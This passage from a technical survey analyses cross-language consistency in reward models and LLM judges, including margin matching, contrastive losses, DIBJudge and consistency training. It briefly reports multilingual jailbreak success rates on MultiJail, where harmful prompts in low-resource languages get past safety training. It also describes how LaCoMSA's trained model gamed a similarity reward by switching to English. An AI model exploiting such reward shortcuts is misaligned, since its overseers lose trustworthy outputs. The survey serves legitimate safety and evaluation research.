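They also tested how consistent GPT-4o's own judgments are across translations. GPT-4o scored parallel Arabic and Spanish texts from 1 to 10, and separately compared the texts in pairs. Its scores differed more between the two languages than its comparisons did, particularly for texts scoring between 3 and 6. Part of the comparisons' advantage is automatic, because comparing two texts in the same language cancels any constant offset in that language's scores. The result is still a good reason to transfer preferences between languages instead of scores, but those preferences can't show whether a given score means the same in both languages.

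The final scores don't settle that question. Chen and colleagues divided the scores of each language's top documents by the Chinese figure, which gave 0.92 for Spanish and Thai, 0.84 for Korean, 0.74 for Japanese and 0.69 for Tagalog. They link the low Japanese and Korean figures to translation quality. That could explain the Japanese figure but not the Korean one, because the experts rated Korean translations about half a point higher than Thai ones. The ratios are also hard to interpret because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score would change them. The best Tagalog pages may score lower than the best Chinese ones because they are worse or because the rater still has an offset. Telling the two apart would take human ratings of native documents on a common scale.

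### Matching the margins

Margin matching directly addresses the compression that Son and colleagues found in lower-resource languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used it to make models that answer questions refuse harmful requests in more languages. They treat the model's average log-probability per token as a score:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. For each harmful prompt, they subtract the score of an unsafe response from that of a safe one. They call the result a "reward gap", but it is a margin, not a score gap.

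In Llama 3.1 8B, this margin averaged 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic, 0.29 in Korean and 0.05 in Swahili. Harmful prompts succeeded 9%, 15%, 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the model to reproduce its English margin in the other languages, by minimising the average of

( β · m_target − m_English )² + ‖h − h₀‖²

Here m_target is the margin in the target language, which changes during training. m_English is the original model's margin for the English version of the same pair, and it stays fixed. β is a scaling factor, set to 1 for Llama. The second term keeps h, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, close to the original representation h₀.

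The training data consisted of 100 harmful prompts in English and six other languages. The safe response was the model's own English refusal, and Google Translate produced the other versions. On MultiJail, a set of harmful questions translated by native speakers, Llama's average attack success rate over six languages fell from 31.9% to 5.5%. (The paper gives the new average as 5.98%, but its six rates average 5.50%.) The best of the other preference-training methods lowered it to 11.5%. The rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8% for Gemma 2, and from 37.6% to 30.3% for Qwen2.5, which used Chinese instead of English as the reference. Qwen2.5 still failed on 92% of Swahili prompts, partly because the test counts an irrelevant answer as a failure.

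Most of the safety gain seems to come from requiring a wide margin in every language, and little of it from copying the English margin on each item. When Zhao and colleagues replaced every English margin with the constant 1.58, the success rate on Llama was 5.1%, slightly lower than with the real margins. General conversation scored 5.17 out of 10, slightly below the 5.25 with the real margins but no worse than before training. These results cast doubt on their explanation that the improvement comes from the detailed signal in each English margin.

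The target margin still has to be well chosen. With a constant target of 0.1, harmful prompts succeeded 56.9% of the time, far more often than before training. A constant of 2.0 reduced this to 2.1% but lowered the conversation score to 4.47. Matching the margins to Bengali, where the model barely distinguished safe from unsafe responses, raised the success rate to 58.2%.

Fixing the reference also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues recalculated the English margin from the model in training, Llama's average success rate rose to 64.7%, and its English rate rose from 14.6% to 56.5%. They suggest that the model can then match the margins by shrinking both towards zero, which would explain why English got worse too. Gemma and Qwen did not collapse, but both did worse than with a fixed reference. A preference loss that keeps rewarding wide margins gives a reward model some protection, but the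 result is a reason not to let both sides of a consistency term move freely.

### Why matched margins leave the offset

Matching margins cannot remove a language offset, because the offset is in both scores and cancels in each margin. Let d_w be the score gap for the better response and d_l the score gap for the worse one. The difference between the two languages' margins is d_w − d_l. A squared penalty on both gaps separates into two parts:

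d_w² + d_l² = ½(d_w + d_l)² + ½(d_w − d_l)²

The first part grows with the average gap, which includes the offset. The second part is half the squared difference between the margins, and margin matching penalises only this part. If both Hindi responses score 3 points too high, the squared penalty is 18, all of it in the first part.

The table applies the three methods to the earlier English scores of 2.0 and 0.5, with three possible sets of Hindi scores. The neutral-pair column gives the average rise above the minimum, and the mixed-language column averages both directions. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

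| Hindi scores, better and worse | Neutral pairs | Mixed-language pairs | Matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English: 2.0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Shifted: 5.0, 3.5 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Compressed: 1.5, 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The remaining offset does no harm for Zhao and colleagues' purpose, since a model that answers a Swahili question in Swahili only has to prefer a safe Swahili answer to an unsafe one. The offset would still matter in a reward model used with the same threshold for every language.

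A developer could match margins to correct compression and then subtract each language's average to remove the offset. Unlike neutral pairs, this combination would not force every pair of parallel responses to the same score. It would still allow a gap between languages that both responses to a prompt share, for instance because the prompt is harder to understand in Hindi. Zhao and colleagues trained only models that answer questions, so the combination is untested on reward models.

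## Contrastive objectives and language-neutral representations

A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the *representation*, and its last layer computes the score from that list. A *contrastive objective* compares representations, whereas penalties on score gaps, neutral pairs and mixed-language pairs all compare the final scores. If a Hindi answer and its English version had the same representation, they would get the same score whatever the last layer had learned.

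### The InfoNCE loss

A contrastive objective trains a model to find a text's match among several candidates. The usual loss is called InfoNCE. For English answer i in a batch of N answers, each with a Hindi version, it is

L_i = −log [ exp( sim(h_i, g_i)/τ ) / Σ_j exp( sim(h_i, g_j)/τ ) ]

Here h_i is the representation of the English answer, called the *anchor*, and g_i is that of its Hindi version, the *positive*. The sum runs over all N Hindi answers in the batch, and the N − 1 that belong to other English answers are the *negatives*. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) uses this kind of loss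 to train a sentence encoder, with altered copies of a sentence as positives and the rest of the batch as negatives.

The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right match. Take a batch of three answers, on treating a burn, on why the sky is blue and on baking bread, with τ = 0.1:

| English anchor | Similarity to Hindi burn | Similarity to Hindi sky | Similarity to Hindi bread | Probability of right match | Loss |
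|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Sky | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Bread | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The average loss is 0.49. Training reduces it by raising the similarities on the diagonal and lowering the others. The push on each negative's similarity is proportional to the probability the model gives that negative. In the burn row, the Hindi sky answer has a probability of 0.27 and the bread answer 0.013, so training pushes the sky answer's similarity down about 20 times as hard. Negatives that the model already tells apart from the positive have almost no effect on training.

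### Negatives decide what the representation keeps

Contrastive training with unrelated answers as negatives aligns topics across languages but does nothing to preserve differences in quality. If one answer about burns recommends cool running water and another recommends butter, a representation that recorded only the topic would give both the same vector, and a reward model using it could not score the better answer higher. The contrastive loss would still be close to zero, because the topic is almost always enough to match an answer with its translation when the other candidates are about different subjects.

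The candidates for the English answer about running water can also include the Hindi butter answer. If the two Hindi answers have the same representation, each gets at most half the probability, so the loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69. The loss can fall further only if the model represents the two answers differently.

The contrastive loss still doesn't specify which answer is better. It matches good answers with good ones and bad answers with bad ones, so swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would leave it unchanged. The preference loss has to teach the model which group is better. The model may also separate the two versions by something other than quality, such as length if the worse version is always shorter.

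Unrelated negatives can also leave a language offset in place, for much the same reason that the Bradley-Terry loss does. Every candidate in the example is in Hindi, so anything that all Hindi representations share affects them all about equally. Suppose the three English representations have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each Hindi version adds the same component of length 0.5, at right angles to all three. Each anchor then has a similarity of 0.89 to its positive and 0 to the negatives, so the loss is only 0.0003. But if the last layer gives the added component a weight of 6, every Hindi answer scores 3 points higher than its English version.

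Using a worse *English* version of the same answer as a negative would reveal the problem. If its similarity to the anchor is 0.95, higher than the Hindi positive's 0.89, the loss rises to 1.01. Removing the Hindi component lowers the loss to 0.47.

| Negatives for an English anchor | What the model has to represent | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated Hindi answers | Topic | Quality disappears; a Hindi offset remains |
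| Worse Hindi version of the same answer | Topic and the difference between versions | A Hindi offset remains |
| Worse English version of the same answer | The difference between versions, more strongly than the language | The difference may be length or style instead of quality |

### From distance to score gap

Most reward models compute the score with a linear last layer, s = w · h + c, where w is a list of weights, h is the representation and c is a constant. For an English answer and its Hindi version, the constant cancels:

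|s_English − s_Hindi| = |w · (h_English − h_Hindi)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h_English − h_Hindi‖

The double bars stand for length, so the last factor is the distance between the two representations. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the score gap is at most the length of the weight vector w times this distance. The two are equal only when the difference between the representations points along w.

The limit can be loose. For representations of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 sim), so with weights of length 10, a similarity of 0.90 allows a gap of up to 4.5 points. Even a similarity of 0.99 may not be enough, because it allows a gap of up to 1.4 points, nearly as large as the 1.5-point margin in the earlier Hindi example.

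The same inequality limits the margin between a better and a worse answer. If a contrastive objective pulls both towards the same point, the margin has to shrink unless the weights grow, and larger weights widen the score gap between languages again. Halving every distance, for example, doesn't help if the preference loss then doubles the weights. Parallel answers therefore need to be much closer together than good and bad answers are.

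Cosine similarity also ignores length. If a Hindi representation points in the same direction as the English one but is 20% longer, their similarity is exactly 1, but their scores can still differ. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss to safety training that makes representations of the same content in several languages point in the same direction. The paper applies this loss to models that answer questions. In a reward model, such a loss would limit the score gap only if the representations also had equal lengths.

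The inequality does not hold in reverse, because two representations can be far apart and still get equal scores if they differ only in ways that the last layer ignores. A contrastive objective is therefore stricter than a penalty on the score gap. This strictness could erase information that the evaluator needs, or it could make the consistency carry over better to new texts and to a retrained last layer. Determining its effect would require an experiment.

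When a judge writes its score, the inequality applies to the relative odds of two possible digits, because a language model computes those odds from its last representation in the same linear way. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the score also depends on that reasoning, so matching the representations of the two responses no longer guarantees similar scores.

### Close relatives of the missing experiment

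No published study seems to train a reward model with a plain contrastive loss on parallel responses. The nearest is perhaps *Bridging the Semantic Gap* (2025), which trains a model to turn questions in several languages into database queries. Part of the reward comes from an encoder trained on triples of a question, its translation and an unrelated question. The loss requires the translation to be closer to the original than the unrelated question is, by a margin of 0.5. The encoder is trained on parallel questions, not parallel responses, and its negative examples differ from the original question in topic.

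The reward is the similarity between the question and its English version, and according to the paper, it doesn't explicitly depend on the query the model writes. If so, every answer to a question gets the same reward, which cancels out when GRPO compares answers within a group.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) also takes its reward from an encoder, trained with translations as positives and the rest of the batch as negatives. The paper reports that, in a small set of sentence pairs, similarity scores were higher for pairs that were closer in meaning. This is a useful check that the encoder measures meaning, but a reward based on meaning alone may not distinguish a fluent answer from a clumsy one.

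The "contrastive" in *CroCo*'s full title refers to training on contrasting pairs of good and bad responses, not to a loss like InfoNCE. The paper also reports that when the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored a model's own responses, the scores had similar averages and spreads in every language. This might mean that the reward model has a small language offset. But the responses were not parallel across languages, so an offset could also have cancelled out a real difference in quality.

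### A test for preferring machine translation

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DIBJudge, a judge whose training includes a contrastive task and aims to stop it from preferring machine-translated text to human-written text. Both texts in each comparison are in the same language, so this bias is a different problem from the score gap between languages.

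The study used texts from Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, with 200 items per language from ten languages at each of three resource levels. NLLB-200-3.3B, a translation model, produced the machine versions by back-translation, and the two versions of each text were kept within 5% of each other in length. Bias is again the share of verdicts that favor the machine version, counting only verdicts that stay the same when the two versions are shown in the opposite order. GPT-4o's bias was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

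Which value is good depends on the setting. In the *parallel* setting, both texts are correct, so a judge with no preference should score about 0.5. A value near 0 would mean that the judge almost always prefers the human text, which is right only if that text is better. In the *perturbed* setting, the machine's version contains a deliberate mistake, so a good judge should score close to 0, but a high value can simply mean that the judge missed the mistake.

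The examples printed for the perturbed setting make this worse. For two of the three datasets, the "machine" answer matches the human answer word for word except for the changed facts, with no sign of back-translation. If those examples are typical, much of the test measures whether judges notice errors. The "human" answers are also not all native writing, since the references include high-quality translations.

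### Two suspected causes

Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges confuse a text's quality with its closeness to English inside the model and with its predictability. To measure closeness, they average the representations of English texts at each layer, take the cosine similarity between the text's representation and that average, and then average over the layers. They measure predictability by the average negative log-probability per token, as in the earlier tests of uncertainty, but after the model has seen an English translation of the text.

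The machine's version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version was. In the cases it won, it also tended to be easier to predict.

These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to trace the bias to particular training data. The evidence on closeness to English is also inconsistent. The main text reports that the machine's win rate falls as the human text becomes closer to English relative to the machine text. An appendix uses the same name for the measure but describes it as structural divergence from the source, and reports that the win rate rises with it.

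### One branch to judge, one to discard

DIBJudge passes the text through a small encoder that produces two representations. The *robust* branch goes to the judge, a Qwen3 model that writes the verdict from it. The *bias* branch is there to absorb closeness to English and predictability, and nothing uses it after training. The total loss is

L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_separate

where β, γ and λ set the weight of each term.

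L_task is the ordinary loss for writing the correct verdict. L_compress limits how much information the robust branch can carry. For each token, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every feature instead of a fixed value, and the judge receives a random draw from that distribution. Each feature adds a penalty of ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²). A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, but it is pure noise. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 carries a clear signal and adds a penalty of 2.3, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the verdict.

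L_bias trains the bias branch on two tasks. In the contrastive task, an InfoNCE loss aligns representations with those of back-translated text. In the other, the branch predicts which of several bins the text's log-probability falls into. The paper doesn't specify the positives and negatives for the contrastive task. It describes aligning representations with back-translations in one sentence but calls back-translations the negative in another.

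L_separate sums the squared covariances between each feature of the robust branch and each feature of the bias branch. It is zero when no feature in one branch has a linear relationship with any feature in the other. If the features are jointly Gaussian, a value of zero means the two branches are independent. In general, though, features can have zero covariance and still be dependent, as x and x² are when x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

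The abstract on the ICML 2026 page describes a different kind of compression, which replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a fixed list. In the March preprint's tests, this variant had slightly lower bias than the random-draw version (0.082 against 0.091) but also lower accuracy (84.9% against 89.3%), which the preprint calls a collapse in usefulness. The results below are from the preprint and use the random-draw version.

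### Higher accuracy within each language

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the training data of mR3, another family of multilingual judges. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Judge | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | RewardBench, English | MM-Eval, 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.75 | 85.96 | 71.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 86.12 | 88.81 | 82.20 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 88.58 | 90.10 | 85.29 |
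| DIBJudge-Qwen3-4B | 89.84 | 90.32 | 85.16 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.37 | 91.01 | 87.53 |

mR3-Qwen3-8B is the fairest comparison for DIBJudge because the two share a base model and training data, though DIBJudge adds a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder. DIBJudge leads by 2.8 points on M-RewardBench and 2.2 on MM-Eval. On MM-Eval it gained 4.0 points in Swahili and 2.0 in English, so the accuracy gap between the two languages narrowed from 12 points to 10.

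In English reasoning, DIBJudge scored 89.6%, below both the untrained Qwen3-8B (93.5%) and mR3 (97.5%). Its reasoning accuracy across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench was 96.0%, and the paper does not explain why its accuracy in English alone was so much lower.

All of these figures are within-language accuracy. Nobody has measured whether DIBJudge gives parallel responses more similar scores.

### Bias reductions that depend on the table

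The headline result is that DIBJudge reduced bias by 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya, a set of open-ended instructions, and 75% on XL-Sum, a set of news summaries. The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues don't state which setting those percentages come from, and their other tables give quite different values for what looks like the same method:

| Setup | Comparison | Bias before | Bias with DIBJudge |
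|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, perturbed: high, mid, low resource | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.074, 0.085, 0.117 | 0.012, 0.013, 0.097 |
| Aya, perturbed: high, mid, low resource | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.103, 0.138, 0.266 | 0.043, 0.055, 0.164 |
| XL-Sum, perturbed: high, mid, low resource | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.086, 0.123, 0.168 | 0.022, 0.012, 0.069 |
| Test run alongside other biases | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.247 | 0.083 |
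| Removing loss terms | Compression only | 0.124 | 0.031 |
| Removing the bias branch's tasks | Neither task | 0.421 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3-8B instead of Qwen3 | No separation | 0.284 | 0.142 |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable. In the perturbed tests, the average reduction over the three resource levels is 62% on Belebele, 52% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum, so only the XL-Sum average matches the headline result.

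On Belebele, bias fell by only 17% in low-resource languages, against about 84% in the others, although the paper claims its strongest improvements in low-resource languages. Compression alone raised low-resource bias from 0.117 to 0.194. Compression removes detail, and a judge probably needs more detail in languages it handles poorly.

In all nine low-resource languages listed for Belebele, DIBJudge's bias is half that of the compression-only version, to within rounding. DIBJudge's values varied between runs by about 0.02 to 0.04, on averages of roughly 0.1. With that much variation, separate measurements would normally give ratios that differ more between languages, so these figures need independent confirmation.

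The size of the contrastive task's contribution is also uncertain. In one ablation, a test that removes parts of the method, bias was 0.421 with neither of the bias branch's tasks, 0.312 with only the contrastive task, 0.279 with only the predictability task and 0.147 with both. Accuracy rose from 87.12% to 89.18%. The tasks account for most of the improvement in this test.

Another ablation suggests that the bias tasks do little to reduce bias. With compression and separation but no bias tasks, the bias was 0.039, and adding the tasks lowered it only to 0.031. With the separation term alone, it was 0.053. It is puzzling that separation helps without the tasks, because the bias branch then has no particular reason to contain anything about translation, and staying uncorrelated with it should not help much. The tasks look more useful for accuracy, which rose from 88.55% to 89.85% when Zhang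 and colleagues added them.

They also trained a simple linear classifier on each representation to tell human from machine-translated text. It was right 96.1% of the time with the bias branch, 82.4% with the representation from ordinary fine-tuning, and 50.3%, no better than guessing, with the robust branch. This is good evidence of separation, at least for information that a linear classifier can find. But it is hard to reconcile with the bias values near zero, because a judge that couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart would choose the machine's version about half the time in the parallel setting. Values near zero make sense if the judge was detecting the added mistakes.

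DIBJudge also reduced two biases that its training had not targeted. The correlation between a response's length and its rating fell from 0.553 to 0.314, and the preference for the model's own responses fell from 0.314 to 0.219. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* applies a related idea directly to reward models, with length bias as its main example. A branch that captures which language a text is in might similarly reduce language bias, but this would need testing on parallel responses.

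### Towards English or away from it

Ordinary alignment would pull Hindi representations towards English ones and compute the score from the result. DIBJudge instead captures closeness to English in one branch, keeps the branch used for judging uncorrelated with it, and discards the first branch. If Zhang and colleagues are right that judges give higher scores to text simply for being close to English, ordinary alignment could strengthen that bias. It might work best on translated Hindi, which resembles the training pairs, and leave native Hindi writing with representations further from English and lower scores.

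The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because "close to English" has two meanings. InfoNCE brings a Hindi answer closer to its own English version than to other answers. Zhang and colleagues measure closeness to the average of all English texts, which reflects what those texts have in common rather than the content of any one of them. An evaluator could in principle match answers by content while ignoring how close each one is to that average. A developer could also align every version of an answer with the average over all languages instead of with English. No published work seems to have tested either idea on an evaluator.

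In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) tested closeness to English as a reward for training a model that writes answers. They started from the observation that a language model's middle layers group answers by question, while its final layers separate them more by language. They sampled ten answers to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German and French, and ten to the English version. The reward for a non-English answer was its average cosine similarity to the English answers at layer 15 of a 32-layer Llama 3 model. They used the rewards to build preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO.

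The model learned to answer in English. Before training, 81% of its answers on one benchmark, averaged over the five languages, were in the language of the prompt. After two rounds of training, that share was 99.9% for English prompts but below 1.4% for each of the other four languages. The average win rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 12.3% to 6.4%. Switching to English was an easy way for the model to make its answers resemble English ones, and its middle layers did not distinguish the languages enough to prevent this.

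LaCoMSA adds a weight that depends on the final layer, where language is easier to detect:

φ = sim(answer, average of target language) − sim(answer, average of English)

reward = r × σ( α(φ − r) )

Here r is the original similarity reward and α is 0.5. Suppose a Russian answer has r = 0.80 and φ = 0.3, and an English answer to the same prompt has r = 0.90 and φ = −0.3. The weighted rewards are 0.350 and 0.319, so the Russian answer wins despite its lower r. But the weighting has a modest effect. If φ is only 0.1 for the Russian answer and −0.1 for the English one, and the English answer has r = 0.95, the English answer wins by 0.353 to 0.331.

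In practice the weight was strong enough. After two rounds, 91% of answers were in the right language, and the win rate had risen to 19.1%, slightly above the 18.2% for the implicit rewards of Yang and colleagues. On a second Llama model the two methods were practically equal, at 22.07% and 22.02%. *Think Natively* uses a similar combination to train models to reason in other languages. It rewards agreement with the English reasoning and subtracts 1 if the reasoning or the answer is not in the language of the question.

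A reward model writes no text, so aligning its representations with English could not make it drift in this way. But if it gave higher scores to answers that resemble English ones, a model trained on those scores could drift. *LaCoMSA* also suggests that the choice of layer matters. The scoring head usually reads the last layer, where Tran and colleagues found that answers to the same question in different languages came least close to forming a single group. Aligning a reward model's middle layers might therefore leave much of the score gap intact.

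The LaCoMSA experiments also tested, unintentionally, whether a judge penalises answers in the wrong language. On a conversation benchmark, GPT-4o rated single answers from 1 to 10. After one round of training without the language weight, the model's answers to Russian prompts averaged 8.18, though only 30% of them were in Russian. The original model's answers averaged 6.01, with 57% in Russian, and LaCoMSA's averaged 7.96, with 71% in Russian. The content may have improved enough to outweigh the wrong language, but GPT-4o evidently did not penalise the wrong language much. On the other benchmark, where GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference in the target language, training without the language weight lowered the win rate on Russian prompts from 11.1% to 7.0%.

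## Agreement training for judges that write their verdicts

A judge writes its verdict as text, such as "correct", "A" or "4", often after a paragraph of reasoning. The squared penalty requires a number that changes smoothly as training adjusts the model, but a written verdict changes abruptly from one word to another. The probability of each verdict does change smoothly, so agreement training for judges would compare those probabilities across languages.

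### The divergence between two verdict distributions

A judge's *verdict distribution* is the probability it gives to each possible verdict on a response. If the judge answers immediately, developers can read the distribution from the probabilities of its first token. Liu, Fan and Fu did this for Qwen3.8-27B by taking the 20 most likely first tokens, keeping the valid answers and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

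The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over the possible verdicts v. Suppose a judge accepts an answer with probability 80% in English and 55% in Hindi. Then

D(English ‖ Hindi) = 0.80 log(0.80/0.55) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.45) = 0.300 − 0.162 = 0.138

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the languages gives 0.159, so a developer has to choose an order or average the two values. If training holds the English distribution fixed and minimises D(English ‖ Hindi), it raises the Hindi probability of acceptance to 80%.

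This differs from counting how often verdicts match. A judge that always gives its likelier verdict accepts the answer in both languages, so counting matches would show no inconsistency. But a judge with almost no divergence can still change its verdict on close cases. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the verdict would flip even though the divergence was only 0.0008.

The divergence also does not account for the order of the scores on a five-point scale. Suppose a judge gives an English response a 4 with probability 80% and each other score with probability 5%. If the most likely score in Hindi is 5, also with probability 80% and 5% for each other score, the divergence is 2.08 and the average score differs by 0.75 points. If the most likely Hindi score is 1 instead, the divergence is still 2.08, but the average differs by 2.25 points. A developer who cares about score levels could add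 a penalty on the difference between the average scores.

Reasoning complicates the calculation. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over every piece of reasoning c that the judge might write:

p(v | x) = Σ_c π(c | x) π(v | x, c)

Here x is the judge's whole input and π gives the judge's probabilities. Once a judge has finished reasoning, it usually gives one verdict a probability close to 100%. Comparing one English run with one Hindi run might therefore set 99% against 2% for the same verdict, even if other runs would have ended differently. The practical solution is to sample many runs and count the verdicts. With 32 runs, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. Counting also provides no gradient for training, so a judge that reasons needs reinforcement learning or a set of fixed examples to imitate.

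### Using disagreement without training

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, reduced disagreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages without training any weights. In their method, SEMJ, the judge decides whether an answer is correct and explains why. It also translates the item into other languages (four in the main experiments) and evaluates each version separately. If the verdicts match in too few pairs of languages, the judge reconsiders with all the verdicts and explanations in its prompt, for up to three rounds.

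The method stops early when at least 80% of the pairs of verdicts agree. With four verdicts, a single different one lowers agreement to 50%, so the method stops early only when all four agree.

Fu and Lu built yes-or-no items from six multilingual datasets by pairing each question with a right or a wrong answer at random. Guessing would therefore be right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in percent:

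| Dataset and task | Judge alone | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA, cause and effect | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Wino-X, what a pronoun refers to | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Wino-X-Mt, translation | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| XStoryCloze, story endings | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Belebele, reading comprehension | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
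| MMLU-ProX, knowledge | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

SEMJ scored 1.4 to 6.0 points higher than the judge alone. It scored 0.5 to 4.2 points higher than having the judge reconsider in one language, which is a fairer comparison because both methods give the judge another chance. Stronger judges improved too. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 went from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 88.6%.

The vote across languages did slightly better than the judge alone on four datasets and much worse on the other two. Fu and Lu attribute this to noise, but independent mistakes should make a vote more accurate. If five languages were each right 58.6% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 66% of the time. A vote is less accurate than the average language in it when the wrong majorities are narrower than the right ones. If 85% of languages are right on 49 of 100 items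 and 33% are right on the other 51, average accuracy is about 58%, but the vote gets only 49 items right.

The Wino-X figure for voting may also be wrong. With 84 test sentences in four languages, no number of correct verdicts gives the reported 50.44%, even averaged over five runs. That percentage matches 57 out of the 113 items in the translation dataset. The evidence that voting can do serious harm therefore comes mainly from XCOPA.

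Fu and Lu also report higher agreement between languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, but those figures can't describe agreement on the verdicts themselves. GPT-4.1 alone was right on 94.6% of the XStoryCloze items, so its verdicts in two languages could differ on at most about 11% of them. With right and wrong answers equally common, kappa would be at least 0.78, but they report 0.29. They may have measured agreement on whether each verdict was correct, which would give lower values. The accuracy gains are therefore better evidence for the method.

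Disagreement between languages seems to be a useful signal for when to reconsider a verdict. When at least three quarters of language pairs agreed, the first round of reconsideration changed 5.7% of verdicts and corrected 3.0%. When between half and three quarters agreed, it changed 18.1% and corrected 11.9%. If these are shares of all items in each group, reconsidering introduced errors almost as often as it fixed them in the higher-agreement group, but only about half as often in the lower-agreement group.

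One of the paper's examples of a successful correction seems to be an error. The premise is that a candle's flame has gone out, and the proposed *effect* is "I blew on the wick". In Vietnamese, the judge rejected this because blowing would be a cause, which is correct for the example as printed. After reading an Italian explanation of how blowing puts out a flame, the judge accepted the answer, and this second verdict matched the dataset's label.

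The method takes a lot of compute, since one verdict can require several translations and a dozen or more judgments. Fu and Lu suggest fine-tuning a judge on the revised verdicts, which would be a form of agreement training, but they didn't try it.

### Direct consistency optimisation

Liu, Qi and colleagues developed direct consistency optimisation for models that answer questions. Let ρ be the original model, x a question, y a candidate answer, and x′ and y′ their translations. The method first calculates a target for the trained model:

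target(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × ρ(y′ | x′)^β

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. An answer gets a high target probability if the original model considered it likely in both languages. The weight β sets the influence of the other language. The training loss is

loss = Σ_y | z(y | x) − log ρ(y | x) − β log ρ(y′ | x′) |

where z is the trained model's score for an answer before conversion into a probability. A second loss does the same for x′, with its own weight β′. The target comes from the original model and stays fixed during training.

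With β = 1, the earlier verdicts of 80% and 55% give products of 0.44 for accepting and 0.09 for rejecting, so the target is 83% in both languages. The target is more confident than either original verdict because the method treats the two languages as separate pieces of evidence. The effect grows with more languages. If twelve languages each accepted an answer with probability 60%, multiplying the verdicts with equal weight would give 99%. But the twelve verdicts come from one model that has much the same knowledge in every language, so they do not justify that much confidence.

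The experiments covered nine models and 26 languages across three question-answering datasets. Liu, Qi and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how a model ranks the candidate answers in each language, giving the most weight to the top answers. They jointly trained five of the models on 12 languages, without using correct answers, and consistency rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Average accuracy outside English rose by 0.5 to 9.6 points, and English accuracy also rose in every model.

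The same experiment tested CALM, a method that trains models on majority votes. CALM lowered accuracy outside English in three of the five models, by up to 5.0 points. Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to random answers in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but they excluded both languages from this experiment. Another possible cause is shared errors, which can make the majority answer wrong.

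They added Swahili and Yoruba in separate tests, each paired with English. An *anchored* language keeps most of its original answers while the other changes more. The table shows the change in points:

| Pair and setting | English accuracy | Accuracy in the other language | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, equal weights | −4.8 | +2.3 | +9.8 |
| Swahili anchored | −11.7 | +0.2 | +10.1 |
| English anchored, with Swahili | Slightly up | +4.2 | +7.2 |
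| Yoruba, equal weights | −15.9 | −1.2 | +11.5 |
| Yoruba anchored | −20.0 | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| English anchored, with Yoruba | +3.0 | +1.4 | +6.0 |

Anchoring English produced the smallest gain in consistency but the best accuracy for both pairs. The setting with the highest consistency was one of the worst for accuracy.

The losses also cast doubt on the paper's explanation of why the method usually improves accuracy. Liu, Qi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B was less certain when it was wrong, so wrong answers should carry little weight in the product. But if the model had merely been unsure in Yoruba, the product would have left the English answers almost unchanged, so the 16-point drop suggests that the model was often confident in wrong Yoruba answers.

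Applying the method to a judge that answers immediately would be fairly simple. The candidate answers would be the possible verdicts, and a verdict such as "4" needs no translation, so the developer would need only parallel prompts and responses. In two of the three datasets, the answers are option letters, which closely resemble a judge's verdicts, so the results on those two are the better guide for judges. When training paired English with one other language, the largest models' consistency rose by 4.6 to 12.6 points on those datasets and by 12.3 to 16.7 points on the third, where the answers are in words.

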